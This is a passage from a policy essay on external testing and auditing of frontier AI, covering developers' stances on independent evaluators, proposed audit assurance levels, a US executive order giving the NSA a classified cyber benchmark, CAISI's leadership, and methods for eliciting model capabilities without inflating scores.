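Anthropic goes furthest in calling for compulsory outside assessment. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called for an effective system of outside testing. In its June 2026 proposals to governments, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "Self-assessment is not enough" and asked for a law requiring the largest developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review. This is much stronger than the "where appropriate" of the Forum, to which Anthropic belongs. Anthropic also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek the most lenient reviewer, and suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. The developer would still run its own tests first, and the evaluator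 would give a second opinion.

Google's position is closer to the Forum's. Under its framework, Google involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", and its testers adapt the harness and computing budget to each threat they consider, much as OpenAI recommends. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts it worked with to test models including Gemini 3. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and lets them choose their methods, but its own experts then rate the severity of the findings and write the reports.

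Google has also tried a technical way to limit the developer's access to a test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google and partners including Singapore's AI safety institute and OpenMined tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment. Google could not see the test questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Hiding the questions prevents contamination but, as with NIST's hidden tests, makes mistakes in the test harder to find. The developer's help in finding them probably matters more for a long test of an agent than for a benchmark with simple questions.

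Microsoft puts more weight on governments. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, its May 2026 announcement of agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, Microsoft argues that companies cannot test for national security risks alone because they lack expertise that governments have. It plans to develop reproducible methods with NIST, including shared datasets and workflows. It also supports AILuminate, a family of fixed safety and security benchmarks from the non-profit MLCommons. Microsoft therefore seems comfortable with a good deal of standardisation.

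OpenAI also supports shared standards, at least outside the playbook. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for a stronger CAISI and explains that OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outsiders can check. Compliance is hard to check if every test is different. The criteria could instead cover how testers choose and justify a setup, which would fit the playbook well but would not make the scores comparable.

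### When the tested company shapes the test

The obvious objection is that a developer can influence its own result by choosing the evaluator, limiting the time for testing, recommending the harness or editing the report. METR (2026) disclosed such limits in its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on background research and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days of access to run a small number of its own tests. METR drafted the summary without payment, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

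Companies have since promised more independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Funding is also a problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

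Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If she is right, fitting a test to the claim does not help much, because a vague claim can be consistent with almost any result. Better funding would not solve this problem, because developers would first have to commit to claims that a test could prove wrong.

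Developers reply that outsiders need their help to test a model well, and that criminals or competitors could use some of what evaluators learn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it gives evaluators deep access to information it cannot publish so that they can share reasoned conclusions about that information. It also thinks that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tested this access arrangement. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not see much of the reasoning.

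The reply is convincing about technical help, but it does not justify letting the developer choose its evaluator or edit the findings. The risks of technical help also depend on the test. In a test of dangerous capabilities, good advice tends to raise the score, which may bring the developer more restrictions, so the main risk is that the developer will hold advice back. In a safeguard test, the developer benefits if the attack fails. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 and might not have thought of those a real attacker would make, so a failed attack would have been less informative than the successful one.

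## The view that independent auditors should examine the whole company

Supporters of company-wide audits want outsiders to test a new model and also check whether a thief could copy its weights, whether staff are already using a more capable model inside the company, and whether managers have overruled the safety team. Readers would not learn these things from test results, even if the developer let an outside evaluator run every test it wanted on the new model and publish all the results.

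*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for having independent auditors examine the whole company. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI employees founded to set standards for AI audits. His co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would be natural candidates to carry out such audits, so some of the people making the proposal could benefit from it.

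On this view, an audit has two parts. Auditors verify what a developer claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. They also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, including laws and the company's own policies. Both parts require deep but secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft and tampering, and harms that arise from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence.

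### What a test of one model can miss

A finding can be correct about one model and still mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

A developer usually has many models, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An audit of the best-known product may miss a riskier one. Developers also keep changing their products by adding tools or loosening filters. As Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, a system that passed a test last month may behave differently today.

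Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software gives it tools and runs it through a long series of steps. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but leave its training computers exposed. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

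Under this proposal, independent auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company has not disclosed. Interviews about who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, help auditors decide how much to trust it.

The argument is convincing for security and internal use, since testing a public product can't establish how secure the company is or how it uses its models internally. The argument is less developed for governance. In January 2026 the authors knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture, and they acknowledged that researchers still need to work out how to combine such different evidence into one assessment of a company's risk.

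### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) because a three-week review can't justify as much confidence as a permanent inspection team. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors get | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems; gaps between written policy and actual practice |
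| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, safety documents, computing and decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
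| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a company claims that its new model can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. AAL-1 auditors would run their own tests for a few weeks and could report that they found no evidence against the claim. AAL-2 auditors would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and use records and interviews to check whether managers had followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, auditors would watch major training runs and releases as they happened, which would make it hard to hide a more dangerous model. AAL-4 auditors would assume that the company might be trying to cheat, and would check its hardware for signs of undeclared training. This is closer to arms control than to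 accountancy, and the authors suggest it could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and they want the leading companies to aim for AAL-2 soon. They count METR's early review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. At every level, they want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the model, its settings or the company's practices change enough to undermine them.

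The paper projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The last two dates look optimistic. AAL-4 relies partly on cryptographic proofs that let a company confirm a fact about its system without revealing the system, and these still needed too much computing power to be practical at scale.

### Nine shortcomings in January 2026

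Brundage and colleagues compared existing outside assessments with their ideal on nine dimensions: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, scale, independence and the maturity of the field.

Reporting was inconsistent, and some developers did not name their evaluators. Most evaluators had roughly the same access as an ordinary customer. Their work was less rigorous than that of the best internal teams, partly because they rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days. They also lost time to low usage limits, software faults and models that changed during the test. There was little standardisation because each evaluator negotiated its own confidential contract.

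Nobody monitored systems continuously, although developers often changed them after an assessment. Assessments usually covered a model's capabilities, not the company's practices. Few developers took part, and the authors knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. Evaluators were not fully independent because they relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The field was also immature, and probably only a few hundred people worked on such assessments full-time.

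Some of this has since improved. METR's October 2026 assessment covered research inside Anthropic, not just a single model, but Anthropic's redactions suggest that access has improved more than reporting.

### AEF-1 and the conditions for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, tried to fix some of these problems with a minimum standard called AEF-1, which it released at its launch in San Diego in December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the launch, lists speakers from METR, RAND, AVERI and SecureBio. It also lists Conrad Stosz, the former acting director of CAISI and the first author of AEF-1.

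*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main conditions of AEF-1. Evaluators need at least the freedom to ask the model any question, and ideally access to its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope, the methods and how they present the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 also bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A report should identify the evaluator, the scope, and any limits on access or publication.

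These conditions are modest, but developers do not always meet them. Even METR, whose staff helped write AEF-1, accepted limits on its time and its control of the text when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. METR disclosed these limits but still had to work within them.

Adan and colleagues also point out that AEF-1 is designed for evaluators who already have enough access to run an assessment. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. Groups that designed tests but did not control the computing power, money or model access were at most partly independent. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran the models.

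Their study treats a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because nobody can withdraw it at will during the funded period, but treats credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. This distinction also matters for well-known evaluators such as METR, which says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

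A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a different one next time. An auditor that hopes for more work might therefore investigate a narrower question or soften a criticism, even if it never lies. A fixed fee does not remove this pressure, and neither does working for free if the auditor needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

An auditor's conflict of interest can do serious harm. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was supposed to check. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

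Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) uses "second-party" for research under contract with the developer and "third-party" for research without one, so an auditor paid by the developer would not count as a third party. The distinction is a useful warning about labels, but researchers without any agreement can't inspect internal records or unreleased models, so a company-wide audit needs some kind of contract. It is more practical to ask who other than the developer could choose and pay the auditor.

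Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would move to another company after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

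A pooled fund would break the financial link between an auditor and any one company, but auditors would still depend on the industry for most of their money. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, would also convene the fund's founding members and provide its first money. And a fund can't force a developer to open its records.

An auditor could instead spread its income across several clients or funders. Rules in other fields often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that earns equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. Brundage and colleagues suspect that such limits would be too strict for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Auditors could take on other kinds of clients, but this would be easier for a big accounting firm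 than for a small group of AI specialists.

Insurers or regulators could also pay. Insurers have reason to want accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* points out that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, already lets a regulator or another outsider commission an audit. So the contracts would not need a new legal model. But there is little evidence on which payment method works best, and Brundage and colleagues do not choose one. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture suggest there has been little so far.

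The paper also proposes rules for individuals. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and audit firms. These rules could exclude many of the best-qualified people, since former developer employees often hold shares in private companies that they can't easily sell. Under the proposals, these people could still do narrow technical work under a lead auditor if they disclosed their holdings.

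Somebody must also supervise the auditors. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for financial auditors and inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To keep the AI and audit industries from controlling it, many of its board members would come from outside both. Several governments would be able to appoint and remove members, and the body would have more than one source of funding.

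Accreditation would have tiers, starting with basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then adding specialties such as biosecurity. This would help buyers avoid incompetent auditors, but it would do less about conflicts of interest, because a qualified auditor can still want to please a client. Having someone other than the developer choose the auditor addresses those conflicts more directly. A fund could make the choice or, as Anthropic has suggested, a government agency could assign auditors at random.

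### Cost, staffing and leaks

For the largest developers, the cost of an audit is not a strong objection. The smallest proposed contribution to the pooled fund, about $10 million, would pay for several AAL-2 audits at the estimated price. Smaller companies have more reason to worry. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might cancel products because they can't handle even a basic audit. They propose matching the level of assurance to the risk, and mention that regulators could grant quick exemptions.

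The shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money. According to the paper, the field could probably audit all frontier developers at the lower levels, but not at the highest. The paper suggests forming teams from large professional firms and small specialist groups, and giving academics extra training. But if a law required audits before there were enough good auditors, firms might produce quick, superficial audits. Auditors may also refuse to examine the most dangerous systems because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn. The paper therefore recommends limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone is still liable for harm.

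Developers also worry about leaks, especially if the same auditor works for their competitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists precautions such as background checks, activity logs and company-managed devices, but warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment. Auditors also have secrets, including test questions that a developer could use to train a model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect auditors' secrets especially poorly.

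OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI have tried testing a model inside secure hardware that protects both sides, though only with a small system that was not in commercial use. Another option is to give each auditor only part of the sensitive information. This limits the damage from a leak but makes it harder for anyone to see the company as a whole, which is the purpose of the audit.

### The risk of false assurance

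An audit can also make people too confident. Financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and the public often expects more from them than auditors promise. People could also expect too much of an AI audit if a company advertised that it had passed an "independent audit" and few customers knew that auditors at AAL-1 take most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level, scope and limitations. This would help insurers and regulators more than members of the public who see only the advertisement.

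A more basic difficulty is that auditors have few demanding standards to apply. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy but specify little of what it must contain. The paper acknowledges this and agrees with Cotra that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. Auditors could add industry best practices and criteria from outside experts, but a company could dispute any criterion it had not accepted. For now, an audit can establish whether a developer kept its promises more reliably than whether those promises were good enough.

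## The view that security agencies should test models in confidence

An auditor might discover that a company's unreleased model can help break the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. Publishing that finding would show hostile governments where to look before anyone had replaced the weak encryption. People who want security agencies to test models argue that the government should keep such findings secret, at least for a while, and that the agencies that break codes and defend military networks are best able to judge them.

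The US government partly adopted this view in June 2026, when an executive order gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which models have especially strong hacking abilities. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks.

### The case for confidential testing

The encryption example resembles a real case. As VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it.

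Even the fact that a model has a capability like this is sensitive, because a rival that learns an approach is working knows where to spend its own computing power, even without seeing the method. The companies and the government kept the secret for months. In early December, the NSA issued a public warning and guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

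This is good evidence that developers need a private way to warn the government. It is weaker evidence for classified tests, because in VandeHei's account the companies reported their own progress, and nothing in it suggests that an NSA test detected the capability.

Another argument, made by VandeHei, is that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, and some of their best tools are classified. CAISI has a staff of roughly 30, according to CNN. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, as Defense One (2026) reported. The NSA's expertise is a good reason to give it access, but it does not follow that the agency should decide which models are dangerous.

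CNN reports that some in the administration wanted the NSA to do the testing, while others thought that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate testing. Britain found a compromise for Zero Energy, in which the civilian UK AISI ran the test and drew on expertise from the National Cyber Security Centre.

Supporters also worry that a published test would help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* explains that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. But secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find, as with NIST's hidden datasets, especially since many of the best cybersecurity specialists have no security clearance.

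### The 90-day draft

Before the order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). President Trump was due to sign a version in May but called off the signing. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full text of that draft, which would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days.

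Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of it and did not want to hinder the country's lead over China. Politico reported that his AI adviser, David Sacks, had warned him that federal review could slow innovation and that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. Some reports instead blamed the absence of leading chief executives from the signing ceremony.

The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, the only substantial difference between the two texts in the section on frontier models. The draft already contained the classified benchmark, the NSA director's role and a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, so the delay shortened the review for developers but did not change who would judge their models.

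### The terms of Executive Order 14409

The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary programme for developers.

The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order gives NIST a consulting role in designing all this and does not mention CAISI.

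Under the voluntary programme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer than the partners.

The trusted partners are meant to give defenders a head start. If a new model can find flaws in the software that banks or water companies use, defenders can look for and fix those flaws before attackers get a similar tool. The order also creates a clearinghouse, run with industry, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes.

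The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also does not specify what should happen if a developer wants to release a model that crosses the threshold.

Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that the scheme is only partly voluntary. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he pointed out that a developer can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the "covered" label or contest the classified test behind it. But the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so it could presumably impose the label mainly on models it can already use.

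The order's benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers, so replacing its work with this benchmark would leave a large gap in testing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models on federal computers would also make those computers a more attractive target for the spies the scheme is supposed to keep out.

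### How voluntary the programme is

Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, predicts that companies could come to feel they must accept the voluntary terms. A developer that stays out could face informal pressure or damage to its reputation, especially if its competitors take part.

The administration has also used other powers. According to CNN reporting carried by KQ2, a local broadcaster, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, because of concerns that people could get around the safeguards. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model at first to partners the government had approved. The administration later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, but a company deciding whether to join a voluntary review would be unwise to ignore them.

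VandeHei reports that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delaying their release. He says the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain what legal authority officials used, so it is unclear whether companies were following orders or agreeing to requests. If he is right, the clause against licensing describes the government's formal powers more accurately than its treatment of developers in practice.

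### The August framework

A White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. The White House has not published it, and that decision had led to a lawsuit by early September, as Hale reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore know about the framework mostly from people who attended briefings.

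According to those people, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several offices will carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" will have limited access.

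Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this last condition to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would briefly restrict new models' internal use, which also worries supporters of company-wide audits. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testing a near-final version better reflects what users will get, but it misses the earlier period when staff may already be using the model.

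The framework was officially complete, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported on 12 August that the White House was still working on testing standards and on the roles of NIST and CISA. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational or that companies had started submitting models through it.

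In September companies still did not know how to begin a review or who would see their models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One person summarised the government's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". That definition may work for three large companies that talk to officials every week, but a smaller developer could not tell whether its next model qualified.

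### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The August framework leaves these models out and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that officials told companies they might include open-weight models later.

The exemption fits the administration's wider policy. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, promoted American open-source AI that same month. The exemption also reflects the limits of a voluntary programme, since many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to submit them to an American spy agency. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What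 Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The government can still test open-weight models after release because it doesn't need the developer's permission to download them, and CAISI has assessed several Chinese ones. But testing after release is too late to prevent harm, because the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, whose developer can add filters later or withdraw it. The exemption makes less sense for American developers, who might have taken part in a review, than for Chinese developers, who would not have.

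Some American developers of open-weight models aren't happy about the exemption either. Nolan reports that they worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has enough access to notice a mistake, such as a threshold so low that it delays harmless models or a weak test harness that misses a dangerous one.

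The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA is using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This experience probably makes its staff better testers. But an agency that benefits from a model's hacking abilities may be reluctant to recommend that the developer remove them.

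There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a powerful model a month early can repair its systems while its competitors wait, and a security company can build products with it. Ropes & Gray warns that this could create a tiered system of access. In August, companies that had been briefed could not tell whether any foreign governments would qualify. Without public criteria, neither officials nor a company they turn down can easily show whether the decision was fair.

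Some critics want to move the work out of the security agencies altogether. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put federal oversight under civilian leadership. She said in a statement quoted by Nolan that the work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

### CAISI's leadership and independence

CAISI is the obvious civilian alternative, but it has had an unstable year. In April the administration chose Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and reversed the decision within days (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The next director resigned after a few months. ABC News reports that the head of NIST now also serves as CAISI's acting director.

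The centre's name changes have followed changes in policy. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. A year later, national security was the administration's main reason for testing models. By October 2026, CAISI had its "super intelligence" name, which the NSA (2026) used when it announced joint advice on AI incidents. The NSA had given its own AI security centre a similar name.

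Control of the centre has also moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

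Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but interference would be hard to detect under an informal arrangement because there may be no record of who asked for what. CAISI also has little legal protection because, as Transformer points out, Congress has not written its duties into law. Moving tests from the NSA to CAISI would therefore put them in a civilian agency without making them independent of the White House.

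### Federally funded research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the classified programme but add an outside check. In October 2026 it proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Universities, non-profits or companies run these centres, which do long-term research for government agencies. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

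The centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity, so the government would not need to build a new institution. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. They would give an independent technical judgement, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

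It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a water company might qualify because many people rely on its systems. This part would be fairly easy to adopt, since describing who may apply reveals nothing about the classified test.

The research centres would be much more independent of developers than of the government. They depend on federal agencies for work, and the proposal counts their existing relationships with the agencies in charge of the benchmark as an advantage. A centre that wanted to keep those relationships might hesitate to tell the NSA that its test was wrong. Requiring the centre to send its assessment to the relevant committees of Congress as well would help, without making anything public. The centre would also need time to do the assessment, and a 30-day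 review leaves little unless it works alongside the NSA from the first day.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department. This would put some distance between the assessor and the NSA, but the centre would take longer to set up. The government does not appear to have responded publicly to the October proposal by early December.

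## Whether to fix the setup or seek each model's best performance

A tester must decide how much help to give a model. Suppose two models get the same prompt, tools and limit of one million tokens, and both fail to break into a simulated network. The comparison is fair, but one might have succeeded with ten million tokens, or with a harness that kept better notes. The tester could instead look for each model's best setup. That would reveal more about what each one can do, but it would be harder to tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or from the effort the tester put into each setup.

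The International Network partly resolves this conflict by separating how a model produces answers from how testers mark them. Marking should always follow the same criteria. Prompts and settings can vary if the purpose is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about that model's ability.

### Drawing out a capability without inflating the score

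UK AISI standardised its elicitation experiments because methods in the field were inconsistent and hard to transfer between models or tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which good elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute. A tester who skips elicitation could therefore badly underestimate a model.

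The protocol recommends setting a baseline and running a pilot study, and the Network's guide adds a three-way division of the test items. Suppose an evaluator has 100 chemistry questions. It first runs the model with a plain setup so that it can tell later whether its changes helped. It reads the model's answers to three exploratory questions and might notice, for example, that the model doesn't follow the required format. It then tries out prompts, tools and reasoning settings on another 75 questions, the tuning set. Once it has chosen a setup, it stops making changes, runs the remaining 22 questions, which it has not looked at before, and reports only the score on those.

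The guide suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. These are rules of thumb, and a very large benchmark would need a smaller share of its data for tuning.

The evaluator should also record every change, including settings it discarded, along with the reason for the change and its effect. AISI has its researchers report failed experiments as well as successful ones. A reader comparing two models should be told if one got 200 rounds of prompt improvements and the other got three.

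Tuning on the same questions used for the reported score inflates that score, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 25 questions, and the model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt it gets. Some prompts will do better than others by luck, and the best of the 20 will score about 58% on average, but the same prompt would score about 40% on new questions. The evaluator can also write hints into a prompt that help only with the questions used for tuning.

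Evaluators must still handle faults that appear during the final run. METR (2024) advised them to distinguish spurious failures, which come from the test setup, from real ones. For example, METR's scoring code once rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Evaluators can correct a failure like that at any stage. If the model plans poorly, which is a real failure, they can try to improve its planning on the tuning tasks, but they should not correct such failures in the final run.

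The three-way split is harder to use for long tests. A cyber range such as "The Last Ones" is a single task with 32 steps, so a tester can't set aside 70% of it for tuning and would need other ranges for that. A held-out test also measures how well a setup works on tasks it wasn't tuned for, while a real attacker might spend weeks adjusting a harness to one company's network. A held-out score may therefore underestimate what that attacker could achieve.

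### What a larger budget changes

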